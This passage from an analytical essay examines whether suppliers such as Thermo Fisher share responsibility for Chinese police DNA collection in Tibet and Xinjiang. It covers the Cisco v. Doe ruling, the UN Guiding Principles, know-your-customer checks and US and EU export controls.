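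Casper also relied on the instrument's speed, which is fewer than 100 samples in eight hours. But at close to that speed, a laboratory would process 4,000 samples in a little over 40 working days. The machine would be free for other work for the rest of the year, and the police could buy more kits for it.

The 2022 order also does not show what else the police bought. By mid-2020 Tibet's police database reportedly had more than 600,000 entries, so someone had supplied the chemicals for several hundred thousand tests. Human Rights Watch found that police in Lhasa announced a 10 million yuan ($1.6 million) purchase of DNA testing and database equipment in 2015, and that the regional police invited bids to build a DNA database in July 2019. The 2019 tender also had a budget of 10 million yuan, according to Chinascope's *China Has Collected Millions of DNA Samples in Tibet*. Each was about nine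 or ten times the size of the 2022 order. The suppliers are unknown and may have been Chinese. Casper wrote that his company had made no "other substantial deliveries in the region", without giving a period or a figure. The company told Radio Free Asia (2024) that it does not "disclose sales by business", so outsiders cannot check.

The word "routine" is also hard to test. Four thousand samples a year is about one for every 900 residents. That may well be normal, but neither Casper nor the spokesperson said what police elsewhere buy for a population of that size.

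Free Tibet's *Tibet group response to Thermo Fisher’s flawed reply* objected to the whole approach. It compared the company to an arms dealer who supplies a government known for shooting its people, and who is complicit whether he sells 1 per cent of the guns or all of them. A small share does not excuse a supplier who contributes to a wrong. But the comparison holds only if these particular kits went into the mass programme, or if police work in Tibet is so bound up with repression that no sale to the police is innocent. Free Tibet takes the second view, saying that law enforcement there "inevitably means monitoring and punishing an occupied people". Casper's letter assumes that police in Tibet mostly do what police do anywhere. The two sides disagree far more about the nature of policing in Tibet than about the number of kits.

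### Cisco Systems v. Doe

On 23 June 2026 the US Supreme Court greatly strengthened the legal side of this view in a case about surveillance technology, not DNA. Practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese authorities outlawed in 1999, had sued the American networking company Cisco and two of its executives in 2011. They said Cisco had aided and abetted their persecutors, meaning that it had knowingly helped them commit a wrong.

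The plaintiffs relied on two laws. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 gives federal courts jurisdiction when a foreigner sues over a wrong "committed in violation of the law of nations". The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 lets a victim sue an individual who "subjects" him or her to torture.

No court has tried the facts of the suit against Cisco. A district court dismissed it in 2014, and judges hearing an appeal from such a dismissal must assume that the allegations are true. Justice Sonia Sotomayor set them out in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the Communist Party wanted a national system, called the Golden Shield, to track Falun Gong believers online, and that Chinese engineers did not know how to build it. They say Cisco campaigned for the contract, presented its technology in brochures at Chinese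 trade shows as useful for the *douzheng*, or violent struggle, against Falun Gong, and called believers "viruses" in its internal files.

Cisco engineers working in the United States then built a system that analysed patterns in believers' internet use, identified individuals and shared the results with the authorities. The plaintiffs say that officials used the system to find, arrest and torture thousands of people. Officials also used family information from the Golden Shield to threaten believers' relatives during sessions meant to force the believers to renounce their faith.

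The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an American advocacy group that filed a brief supporting Cisco, describes the same business as the lawful sale of "networking hardware and software", which Commerce Department regulations permitted. The two accounts are compatible, because Cisco could have complied with every export rule and still have done what the plaintiffs allege.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, decided a broader question than whether Cisco had helped. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Court had held that the Alien Tort Statute does not itself give anyone a right to sue. It had left judges a narrow power to recognise such a right if a defendant had broken a clear and widely accepted international rule and it was prudent to allow the suit. Barrett ended that power for two reasons. First, these suits touch foreign policy. A lower-court judge had pointed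 out that a ruling against Cisco would require finding that the Chinese Communist Party and the Ministry of Public Security had violated international law. Second, under the Constitution, Congress decides who may sue. Under the Court's recent cases, judges must hold back if there is even one sound reason to think Congress might not want a new kind of suit, and Barrett thought there would always be one here.

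She concluded that if courts cannot create a right to sue over the abuse, they cannot create one to sue those who assisted it. She made exceptions only for piracy, violations of safe conduct and offences against ambassadors, the three offences lawyers had in mind in 1789.

Barrett noted that the torture act does not mention aiding and abetting. To "subject" someone to torture is to cause them to undergo it, and she read this as excluding people a step or more removed from the torturer.

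Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, would have let the case against Cisco go ahead. Cisco had not disputed that international law forbids the abuses in question and condemns those who aid them. On foreign policy, she noted that the White House, the State Department and Congress had publicly condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and that China had not objected to this suit, although it had objected to an earlier one. She also argued that judges had not abused their power, citing a study that counted only 300 suits under the statute by 2022, of which 52 succeeded.

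She alone dissented on the torture act, because she thought that a company which sets up a torture chamber "with all the necessary tools" does subject people to torture. Kagan and Jackson accepted the majority's result there, so the vote was 6-3 on the older statute and 8-1 on the newer one, according to *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims*, a summary by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

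David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who had joined a brief for the plaintiffs, wrote that the ruling made it harder to hold American companies liable for complicity in abuses overseas. He was right, and the ruling's effect extends well beyond surveillance technology. But the risk was already small for companies that sell DNA kits. In *Sosa* the Court had rejected a claim over arbitrary detention because the international rule against such detention was too indefinite, and a suit over forced blood samples would probably have faced the same objection.

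### Lawful sales and adapted products

The ruling gives suppliers a defence in court, but it is not a judgment on their conduct, and none of the justices wrote that a company may properly do what the plaintiffs accuse Cisco of doing. Barrett acknowledged that such cases often involve "heinous and inhuman acts" and wrote that the political branches or international bodies might provide redress.

The legality of a sale is therefore not enough to defend it morally. The usual further argument is that the state is responsible for the wrong. But when police force a person to give a blood sample, someone else may share the blame, since two people can both be fully responsible for the same harm. The argument from ordinary police work is better. It depends on the product having a proper use and the supplier having no good reason to think this buyer intends to misuse it.

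A supplier who adapts a product to the abuse loses both defences. If a shopkeeper sells a man a ladder and the man later uses it to burgle a house, the shopkeeper has done nothing wrong. But if he cuts the ladder to the height of a particular neighbour's bedroom window, knowing why the man wants it, he cannot excuse himself by saying that ladders are useful, because the alteration serves only the burglary. If the plaintiffs' account is true, Cisco likewise knowingly adapted its product to the abuse. American courts would still reject the victims' claims under the two statutes, just as they would if Cisco had sold plain routers. This is the clearest reason to distinguish legal liability from moral responsibility.

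The DNA kits are closer to ordinary general-purpose tools. Thermo Fisher adapted its VeriFiler Plus kit to copy all the markers that China's national database requires, but the kit is as useful in a murder investigation as in mass collection. Advertising that presents kits as suited to minorities such as Uyghurs and Tibetans is more troubling, although a kit that works well on Tibetan DNA is also better for solving crimes in Tibet. The design of the kits gives little reason to condemn the sales, so the defence depends on what the company knew. Casper had the reports of mass collection by January 2023, and he responded with an estimate of how many samples one order could cover.

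## The view that suppliers must check their buyers and refuse some sales

Casper's estimate of 4,000 samples a year did not address his critics' main objection, which was to the buyer. Nobody outside the police in Tibet could check what officers did with the tests, whatever the number. Human Rights Watch, Tibetan groups, some of Thermo Fisher's shareholders and Yves Moreau, a bioinformatician at the University of Leuven in Belgium, concluded that a supplier should not sell under those conditions.

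### Police who answer to no court or press

Because the kits are general-purpose tools, the harm from a sale depends on what the police do with them. In many countries a supplier can rely on others to notice misuse. Defence lawyers challenge samples that police took unlawfully, journalists report on databases, and a court can order a government to change its practice, as happened to Britain in 2008. In Tibet nobody independent can do any of this. The investors who filed the 2024 shareholder resolution wrote that police there "are accountable only to the Chinese Communist Party" and concluded that Thermo Fisher could not guarantee how officers would use its equipment. Their text appears in *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Thermo Fisher Scientific Inc*, an entry in the database of PRI, an international investor network.

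The investors also attacked the idea that casework is harmless. They wrote that crime in Tibet includes criticising the government, owning a picture of the Dalai Lama and teaching children the Tibetan language. Taking DNA from a banned photograph to find out who handled it is casework. So even if Casper is right about how the police used his kits, the kits could still have helped them repress people.

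The critics disagree about how far the argument extends. The Tibetan groups campaigned about Tibet. Moreau told The Intercept that DNA databases "across the whole of China" lacked elementary safeguards for fundamental rights, which is why Wang and Moreau want a nationwide halt pending audits, with the company publishing the findings. Human Rights Watch had already put the burden of proof on sellers in 2019, urging firms to show that they had assessed their effect on human rights, even if that meant doing no business with the Chinese authorities.

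Moreau and Wang are more consistent here. The argument relies on the absence of independent courts and a free press, which China lacks in Shanghai as well as in Lhasa. But that premise alone is too broad, because it would rule out sales to the police of every authoritarian state, including those that use DNA only to catch murderers. The argument also needs the premise that the police already collect DNA from people they do not suspect, as China's do.

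Joshua Brockwell of Azzad Asset Management, a Thermo Fisher shareholder, told Radio Free Asia that ending the sales would also protect the company's share value from damage to its reputation. This is a weaker reason to refuse sales, since it applies only when people are likely to find out about them.

### Causing, contributing and being linked to harm

When Wang criticised Thermo Fisher in 2024, she appealed to the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The political scientist John Ruggie produced them as the UN Secretary-General's special representative, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in 2011. They set a standard of conduct for every company, even where national law asks for less. They are not a treaty, and no court enforces them directly.

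A company can be involved in a harm in three ways, and its duties depend on which one applies. The examples below come from the United Nations guide to interpreting the Principles.

| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A restaurant discriminates against customers by race | Stop, and provide a remedy |
| It contributes to harm that someone else does | A company gives a government data on internet users, and the government uses it to prosecute dissidents | Stop contributing, press the other party to end the rest of the harm, and help with a remedy |
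| Its product is directly linked to the harm through a business relationship, without a contribution | Clinics use medical scans to identify female foetuses, which parents then abort | Press the other party to prevent or reduce the harm |

Pressing the other party takes leverage, the ability to change the conduct of whoever is doing the harm. A company that has leverage should use it, and one that lacks it should try to get some, for instance by acting with other companies. If that fails, the United Nations Principles advise the company to consider ending the relationship, after weighing any harm to human rights that leaving would do. They make it harder to demand that a company leave when the relationship is "crucial", meaning that the company depends on it for something essential that it cannot reasonably get elsewhere. A company that stays while the abuse continues should be able to show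 what it is doing about the abuse and accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences.

Thermo Fisher had little hope of persuading the Ministry of Public Security to end a national programme, but it had more leverage over its distributors, who need its authorisation. The Tibetan business was also not crucial in the Principles' sense. The August 2022 order was worth less than a thousandth of one per cent of the company's 2017 revenue, and the company received only payment from the police.

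### Where the DNA sales belong

The dispute is over whether the kit makers contributed to the mass collection or were only linked to it. Nobody argues that they caused it. The medical scans in the table look like a close match for the kits, since doctors and police both bought a useful product and then misused it.

But a company's place on this scale can change. Ruggie (2017), in *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper*, rejected a claim by a group of large banks that they could contribute to harm only through their own activities, such as how they treat employees. He described a continuum between contributing to harm and being linked to it. Where a company falls depends on how far it enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew or should have known about it, and how good its efforts to reduce it were. He gave the example of a bank making a general loan to a private prison company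 accused of severe abuses. If the bank lends without a thorough enquiry and strict conditions, he argued, it has contributed to the abuses, even if the loan was not for any particular prison.

The UN human rights office, OHCHR, gave similar advice about banks in 2017. Lending is useful in itself, so making a loan does not by itself facilitate abuse, but a bank does facilitate it if it knew or should have known of the risk and did nothing to make the client prevent it. A bank that is only linked to an abuse can also come to contribute to it over time if it learns of the abuse and takes no reasonable steps. Selling through intermediaries does not remove the responsibility, because a company can be linked to an abuse through several of them. OHCHR's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), written for technology companies, confirmed that a company may contribute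 to harm when a third party uses its product to cause that harm.

If this reasoning carries over from loans to kits, a company that sold to Xinjiang's police before anyone had reported the mass collection was at most linked to it, while a company that read the reports and kept selling without asking for conditions moved towards contributing to it.

Readers can reasonably dispute that conclusion on three points. The first is whether the kits were used in the mass programmes. OHCHR requires a link between the product and the harm, and doing business with the wrongdoer is not enough. If Casper was right that the Tibetan police used his kits only for ordinary casework, his company was not linked to the mass collection, though the problem of what counts as a crime in Tibet would remain.

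Size may also matter, because OHCHR thought that help with only a trivial or minor effect on the client's conduct would probably not count as a contribution. The effect of an order covering well under one per cent of the samples might be that minor. However, the Principles set no minimum, and one order is only part of a company's sales.

The remaining dispute is about what counts as a reasonable step. Thermo Fisher compared its sales figures with the published reports, which is a kind of enquiry. It also refused to meet the people complaining, although the Principles call for consultation with affected groups. On balance, "linkage" seems the fairest description of its early sales, and "contribution" the fairest description of any later sales that supplied the mass programmes.

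Whether a supplier counts as a contributor matters because contributors owe a remedy. A kit maker cannot delete a profile from a police database in Lhasa, but OHCHR also counts apologies, compensation and measures against repetition as remedies. There is less guidance outside banking. The Danish Institute for Human Rights (2024) found a lack of clear standards on what companies owe to people harmed by their customers.

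### What a KYC check asks

The Principles require a company to look for such risks, but they do not specify how a sales department should handle an order from a police laboratory. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital civil liberties group, set out a procedure in 2011 in *How Technology Companies Can Avoid Being "Repression's Little Helper"*. The EFF wrote it for sellers of surveillance equipment, adapting the checks that American companies already made to comply with export rules and the law against bribing foreign officials.

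The US State Department later wrote a longer version based on the Guiding Principles. EFF (2019) called the September 2019 draft "an excellent template" that developed EFF's own idea. The department published the final guidance on 30 September 2020 and described it as voluntary in *US State Department issues guidance on implementing UN Guiding Principles* (2020). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) refers exporters to the guidance when they ask how to judge an end user.

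According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's summary, *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020), the guidance covers any product that a customer could use to collect identifying information about people, even if the seller did not intend that use. Its examples include biometric identification, so DNA kits seem to qualify.

Suppose a distributor in an inland Chinese province orders kits for 20,000 tests and says that they are for a public laboratory. A supplier following EFF and the State Department would work through these questions:

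1. Who is ordering? The supplier confirms the distributor's registered name and address and looks for it on official lists such as the Entity List.
2. Who owns or controls the buyer? If the buyer is formally private, the supplier finds out how much control a government has over it. This matters in Xinjiang, where the Corps runs both businesses and a police force.
3. Who will hold the kits in the end? "A public laboratory" is not an answer. The supplier asks for the laboratory's name and whether it will pass work to contractors. It is a warning sign if the named end user is probably not the only one.
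4. What will the end user do with them? EFF tells companies to compare the buyer's answer with tender documents, technical questions and support calls, and also with what their own sales staff have been promising. A supplier of DNA kits could also ask how many crime-scene samples the laboratory handles in a year. If the answer is 2,000, the order needs explaining.
5. What is the end user's record? The supplier reads the State Department's human rights reports, UN reports, the press and the work of campaign groups. It can ask an American embassy or local organisations. The warning signs include earlier misuse of similar products, abuse of minorities, and a lack of independent courts.
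6. What will the contract forbid? It should limit the use of the product, restrict who may handle the data, and let the supplier end the contract if it finds evidence of misuse. Resellers should have to make the same checks on their own customers.
7. What has changed since the sale? The supplier repeats the check before each renewal and whenever politics in the country take a turn for the worse. It also needs a safe channel through which people can report misuse.
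8. Should it refuse?

EFF and the State Department disagree about when a company should refuse a sale. EFF wants a company to refuse whenever it can reasonably foresee that the sale will facilitate abuse, or if the government will not state the intended use in the contract and accept audits. The State Department treats a warning sign as a reason to investigate further, and lets the company weigh it against the others. A company under pressure to meet sales targets could satisfy the State Department's standard by writing a memo. EFF's standard is harder to evade, especially because it requires outsiders to verify the process and a named person to run it.

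The sixth question suits software better than chemicals. The State Department recommends cloud access and licence keys that expire, so that the seller can cut off an abusive customer. A seller cannot disable reagents it has already shipped, so the closest equivalent is to ship a few months' supply at a time. Moreau proposed in Mind Matters (2021) that Thermo Fisher and Promega should make distributors promise not to sell to sanctioned bodies, pass the promise down to every later buyer, and face real penalties for breaking it. He was unsure that anyone could enforce such contracts, so he thought the logical course was to stop selling human identification products in China altogether.

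Others doubt that the early questions can be answered. A writer at Errata Security (2015), a computer security blog, imagined a small internet provider in a repressive country that wants a product to defend itself against the government. The same product can be used to spy on users, and the provider has no way to prove that it is not a front for the state. He added that companies reach many markets only through middlemen, whom a know-your-customer rule would drive away.

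Checks on private buyers pose a serious problem because they would hurt too many legitimate customers. *Human Rights and Technology Sales* (Cohn, Timm and York, 2012), an Electronic Frontier Foundation paper, therefore limits the checks to sales where a government is the ultimate end user. Such sales are easier to identify for DNA kits than for network equipment because Chinese police bureaus often put their own names on the tenders, but sales through middlemen remain difficult to check.

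### The report the shareholders wanted

Most of a KYC check happens inside the company, so outsiders cannot see whether the staff did it well. The 2024 resolution at Thermo Fisher sought to address this by requesting an annual human rights impact assessment. The board would have to explain what evidence it had examined and what it had decided about permitting sales to police in regions where abuse could reasonably be expected. It could leave out trade secrets and legally privileged material.

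The filers suggested four topics for the report:

- the nature of policing in the region;
- whether the police treat some groups more harshly than others;
- the proportion of children among the people whose DNA the police test;
- any reports of mass collection by the police, particularly collection aimed at an ethnic group.

The company could omit a topic if it explained why. It would probably have had to omit the number of children tested, since no Chinese police force publishes it. Even that omission would have been informative about the customer, because it would have meant that the company could not find out whether the customer was testing five-year-olds.

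Before the filers withdrew the resolution, one asset manager, Degroof Petercam, had announced that it would vote for it. Campaigners continued to make similar requests. Tenzin Yangzom of the International Tibet Network told Radio Free Asia that her group had requested impact reports and disclosures from the company's ethics team. EFF also favored publicity because when a company announces that it has refused a customer, its competitors can use the finding too.

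### Judges, bans and laboratories

The critics can answer the complaint that nobody elected a company to judge foreign police forces. They can argue that sellers turn away customers every day for commercial reasons, and that a refusal binds no one else. The company also does not have to investigate China by itself, since the evidence in a KYC check comes largely from governments, the UN and the press.

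The objection is stronger when it concerns consistency. American immigration authorities have added millions of profiles of people in administrative detention to the FBI's database, yet the State Department's guidance covers only foreign buyers. A supplier that followed only that guidance would question an order from Lhasa but not one from Washington. The Guiding Principles, however, apply wherever a company operates. A supplier that wants to do more than serve American foreign policy has to ask American buyers the same questions.

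A ban on a whole region can also be called collective punishment, because residents as well as police lose the benefits of forensic DNA. "Punishment" is the wrong word for a measure aimed at the police, but the harm to crime victims is real. The Central Tibetan Administration, the Tibetan government in exile in India, welcomed Thermo Fisher's withdrawal, as did the Tibetan campaign groups. Their support carries some weight, but they are abroad, and nobody can poll the people of Lhasa. The Guiding Principles require the company to weigh the harm to crime victims, and neither Thermo Fisher nor its critics have published an attempt to do so.

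A rule based on the type of customer and the outcome of an audit would avoid the charge, because it would treat Tibet like everywhere else. Wang and Moreau propose such a rule. It would be far more disruptive, however, because it would cut off police laboratories serving 1.4 billion people until the audits were complete.

How much refusing sales would hinder science depends on which sales are refused. A ban on human identification products leaves a hospital or a cancer laboratory free to buy sequencers and nearly everything else. But Wang and Moreau include all forensic genetics laboratories, some of which do academic research of the kind that produced the Dezhou survey. The critics answer that this research has problems with consent. According to a 2026 shareholder proposal listed by ICCR, a journal retracted a Thermo Fisher study in January 2025 because nobody could verify informed consent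 for DNA data from China. That is a good reason to check each of these laboratories, but it gives less support for refusing them all.

### Complicity and the rival seller

The UN's categories reflect an older moral question about when someone who helps a wrongdoer shares the blame. According to the Guiding Principles, the legal standard in international criminal cases is generally knowingly giving practical help that has a substantial effect on the crime. Moral blame can apply below that threshold and comes in degrees. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argued that it depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the helper is for helping, how much the help contributes, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

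Thermo Fisher did not want Tibetan children on a police database, so it bears almost no blame for intent. The wrong is grave, and the company's contribution to it is uncertain. Its responsibility for its own act grew over the years because each new report left it with less excuse for not knowing, so selling the same chemicals could be innocent in 2014 but culpable in 2022.

A supplier's small contribution to surveillance is a weaker excuse than it seems. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, reasoning that nobody will miss a single bean, but the villagers go just as hungry. The excuse is even weaker for DNA kits, because the harm is not spread thinly. Each test that the police use in a mass collection puts a particular person on file, so 4,000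 tests could put 4,000 people on file.

On this view, a supplier can't excuse a sale by saying that someone else would have sold the kits. In Bernard Williams's (1973) classic example, George, a chemist who needs work, can have a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he abhors. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and do it faster. George's refusal would make the world slightly worse, but Williams thought this did not settle the matter, because each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do. People who judge actions only by their results would tell George to take the job.

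Suppliers should be wary of relying, as a general rule, on the excuse that the buyer could get the product elsewhere. If every company that could supply a police force points to the others, none takes responsibility for the sale that one of them made. The claim may also be false, since a rival's kits may cost more, work less well or arrive later. The State Department sensibly treats availability elsewhere as one of several factors in judging how much harm a product could do.

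Defenders of a supplier such as Thermo Fisher cannot excuse a sale by saying that a rival would have made it and also use their best argument for the same order, that refusing it would hurt victims of crime. If a rival would fill the order at once, the laboratory will have its kits anyway, so a refusal does not deprive the rape victim in Lhasa of her evidence. If no rival could fill it, a refusal would hurt her, but it would also hinder the mass collection of DNA.

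EFF answered the complaint about competitors by pointing to bribery. American companies may not use bribes to win contracts, even though some foreign rivals do, and few people think the rivals' conduct would excuse American bribery. Errata Security's writer replied that companies largely get around the bribery law. Another weakness of EFF's comparison is that the bribery ban binds every American company at once, whereas EFF hoped that companies would adopt its checks voluntarily, and expected regulation to become necessary if they did not.

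## The view that governments should set the limits through export controls

The bribery ban applies to every American company, and supporters of export controls want the same for sales to abusive police forces. When one company stops selling voluntarily, the police can buy from a competitor, so the company may lose the sale without protecting anyone. If the law forbids the sale, no American competitor can legally take the order. Companies that ignore campaigners are also less likely to ignore the threat of prosecution. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful breach of the export rules can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

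Some members of Congress who were writing to Thermo Fisher also wanted export controls. In October 2023, according to Biometric Update, a congressional commission called on the Commerce, State and Treasury departments to restrict exports of DNA kits to China, where the authorities were using them for "political identification and racial profiling".

Casper's claim that governments can enforce things a company cannot supports this view, since his critics in Congress could reply that the government should then do so. The view also addresses the complaint that nobody elected a company to judge foreign police, because officials who answer to an elected president would decide. Those officials can draw on information from embassies and intelligence agencies, which sales departments do not have.

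American law mostly governs American goods and companies, so a Japanese or Chinese manufacturer can still take the order unless its own government adopts a similar rule.

### How export law applies to a DNA kit

American export law can require a licence because of what a product is or who is buying it. The Commerce Control List covers products, such as police fingerprint equipment, that need a licence for export to some or all countries. Most DNA profiling kits and genetic analysers are not on the list, although police use them for much the same purpose. They fall into a residual class of ordinary goods called EAR99, after the Export Administration Regulations, and a supplier can normally ship them to China without a licence.

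Export controls on general-purpose scientific tools have to target the buyer, through the Entity List. *US Government Adds 28 Chinese Entities Associated with Human Rights Violations*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, explains that once an organisation is on the list, even EAR99 goods need a licence.

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. It can add an organization by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. To add one, the committee must have reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the organization is acting, or may act, against American national security or foreign policy interests. Human rights abuses can be grounds for listing, but only because the government counts protecting human rights among its foreign policy interests.

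Suppose a broker orders a thousand test kits for the police in Kashgar, in Xinjiang, and another thousand for the police in Lhasa. The Kashgar police are on the list, so the American supplier needs a licence even though its customer is the broker. The requirement applies whenever a listed body is the purchaser, an intermediary or the end user. The Commerce Department would presume that it should refuse the application. The Lhasa police are not on the list, so the supplier could ship the same kits to them without a licence.

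Whether the regulations apply also depends on where goods are made. They cover goods of American origin anywhere, but foreign-made goods only in certain cases, such as when they contain enough controlled American parts. The two kits that a reseller offered to the Shanghai police in 2026 came from a Thermo Fisher factory in Guangzhou. An export rule might not cover such kits even if it named the Shanghai police.

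### Xinjiang's police and the ministry's forensic institute

The Commerce Department added Xinjiang's police to its Entity List on 9 October 2019, more than seven months after Thermo Fisher's own decision became public. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) covers the regional Public Security Bureau, 18 local bureaus and the Xinjiang Police College, along with eight companies such as the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. The department cited repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

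The listing was broader than Thermo Fisher's withdrawal in two ways. The company had stopped selling one group of products, whereas the licence requirement covers everything subject to the regulations. Applications for a few categories, such as items that protect against chemical or biological agents, get a more lenient review. The 18 bureaus also include the police of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, whom the company's wording may not have covered. Promega, whose kit the Corps police had planned to buy in 2015, now needed a licence to supply them, regardless of its own policy.

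On 5 June 2020 the Commerce Department added nine more bodies to the Entity List, calling them all complicit in the abuses in Xinjiang. They included the Ministry of Public Security's Institute of Forensic Science in Beijing, so the listings covered a national laboratory as well as regional police. The institute's entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020) gives a city police bureau in Xinjiang as one of its addresses.

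The institute came off the list on 16 November 2023, the day after President Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed to resume cooperation against illegal drugs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *Entity List Removal* (2023), mentions only a removal proposal and a review, and does not claim that the institute had changed its conduct. The State Department was more open about the reason. Its spokesman, Matt Miller, said the listing had been "a barrier to achieving cooperation" against the trade in chemicals used to make fentanyl (Ching, *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation*, 2023).

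A Commerce Department official later defended the exchange to Congress. The South China Morning Post's *China ‘not willing’ to cooperate on fentanyl crisis until institute was removed* quotes the official as saying that Beijing had since taken "concrete actions", although it was too early to measure results. The official put American deaths from fentanyl at over 100,000, which is closer to the annual total for all drug overdoses. But fentanyl was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year, and an administration could reasonably think that reducing that number was worth a concession.

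Critics objected to the government giving up the listing. Rayhan Asat, a Uyghur human rights lawyer, told Ching that fentanyl was a grave concern but that the persecution of the Uyghurs was also a matter for both parties. Four Republican senators, including JD Vance, now vice-president, wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to restore the listing (Senator Hagerty's office, *Hagerty, Blackburn, Britt, Vance Urge Biden Admin to Return China Lab*).

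Senator Scott and Representative Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, repeated the request under President Trump (Scott and Moolenaar, 2025). They argued that the Biden administration had produced no evidence that the institute had stopped taking part in the abuses. The government does not seem to have restored the listing. A bill that would require it to do so was still pending in both chambers in mid-2026, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group (*Confronting CCP Human Rights Abusers Act*).

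Scott and Moolenaar's point about evidence is the strongest of these because it concerns the institute, not the merits of the fentanyl deal. A supplier that relied on the list alone would have refused the institute's order on 15 November 2023 and accepted the same order two days later, having learned nothing new about the customer. The legal rule binds competitors equally, but the government can give it up in exchange for something else.

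### The 2024 proposal on foreign police

Listing police forces one by one is slow. By July 2024 the Commerce Department had put 103 bodies on the Entity List for human rights reasons, but no listing covered the police in Tibet. That month it proposed a general rule in the Federal Register, *Export Administration Regulations* (2024).

The proposal would have required a licence for sales to any "foreign-security end user" in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, or under certain broader sanctions. The definition covered any body with authority to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force, from national ministries to town police. It could also cover contractors that do such work for the police, and the department gave forensic laboratories and genomic data centres as examples. Officials would have reviewed each application, with a presumption of refusal if they found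 an unacceptable risk of human rights abuse.

The department had asked for public comments on surveillance technology in 2020. Of the 22 responses, 11 favoured controls on end uses and end users over controls on products. Exporters among them pointed out that such products are often widely available and have many uses, so a product control would either fail to prevent abuse or block a great deal of harmless trade. This reasoning applies well to DNA kits.

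Yet the proposal would have missed most DNA kits. Its licence requirement covered only goods on the Commerce Control List, which included police fingerprint equipment but not ordinary profiling kits. If it saw an unacceptable risk, the department could still have notified exporters that any product needed a licence for a particular end user. Control of DNA kits would then have depended on officials sending notices, much as it now depends on officials adding names to the Entity List. The department expected the rule to produce fewer than 200 extra licence applications.

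Comments closed in September 2024, and the department does not seem to have finished the rule. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the department's plans by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, still lists a companion proposal on foreign military and intelligence agencies among the rules expected within a year. It does not list a rule on foreign police as planned, completed or withdrawn. The firm's summary from a year earlier, *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, reported that the department had withdrawn a proposal to change which goods it controls for crime-control reasons, though that may not be the proposal on foreign police. American law still has no general licence requirement for selling DNA kits to foreign police.

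Since 2021, Article 5 of the European Union's regulation on dual-use goods has covered cyber-surveillance products that are not on the EU's control list. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities say that such a product may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. If the exporter learns from its own checks that the buyer intends such a use, it has to tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

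This EU clause ties a company's know-your-customer (KYC) check to a legal duty, which the American rules do only weakly. A European supplier that finds something alarming in a customer's record cannot just note it and ship the goods. But the clause covers only cyber-surveillance products, which the EU defines as those specially designed for covert surveillance through information and telecommunication systems. That definition excludes DNA kits and the pipettes that Chinese police laboratories bought from Eppendorf. Member states may impose their own controls on other dual-use goods for human rights reasons, but a government that does so acts alone, and its exporters must compete with rivals in neighboring countries that may not have the same controls.

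The American proposal defined the buyer broadly but covered too few products, and the European clause covers only one kind of technology. To control exports of DNA kits, legislators would have to combine the American definition of the buyer with a product list that includes the kits. They could also add the European duty to report.

### Measures against Chinese suppliers

While the rule on foreign police stalled, the US government turned to Chinese genetics companies, above all BGI, a large gene-sequencing group based in Shenzhen. In July 2020 the Commerce Department put two BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List over genetic analysis that furthered the repression of Uyghurs, according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *China's Collection of Genomic and Other Healthcare Data from America* (2021). The department added more BGI units in March 2023, among 28 Chinese entities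 listed in that round, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023).

The counterintelligence centre's main concern was Americans' data. BGI bought the American sequencing company Complete Genomics in 2013 and worked with American hospitals and universities. Chinese law obliges companies to help the state's intelligence work. The centre feared that China would use health data to blackmail people abroad and to overtake the American biotechnology industry. It cited the collection of DNA in Xinjiang as proof of what the Chinese state does with such data. These fears are mostly about whole genomes, which Moreau distinguishes from police identification data.

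Three measures followed within a year:

- The BIOSECURE Act, which became law in December 2025, keeps federal money away from "biotechnology companies of concern". Earlier versions had named BGI. The final text left the names to a list for officials to compile.
- In June 2026 the Pentagon included BGI Group, its affiliate MGI Tech and Complete Genomics in its list of Chinese military companies. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Department of Defense Releases Updated 1260H List That Includes WuXi AppTec* (2026) explains that a place on this list has consequences under the BIOSECURE Act for federal contracts and grants that involve biotechnology.
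- On 28 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced an import ban on the goods of BGI Group, BGI Genomics and MGI Tech, effective the next day. Customs officers now presume that these goods involve forced labour, and the importer has to prove otherwise.

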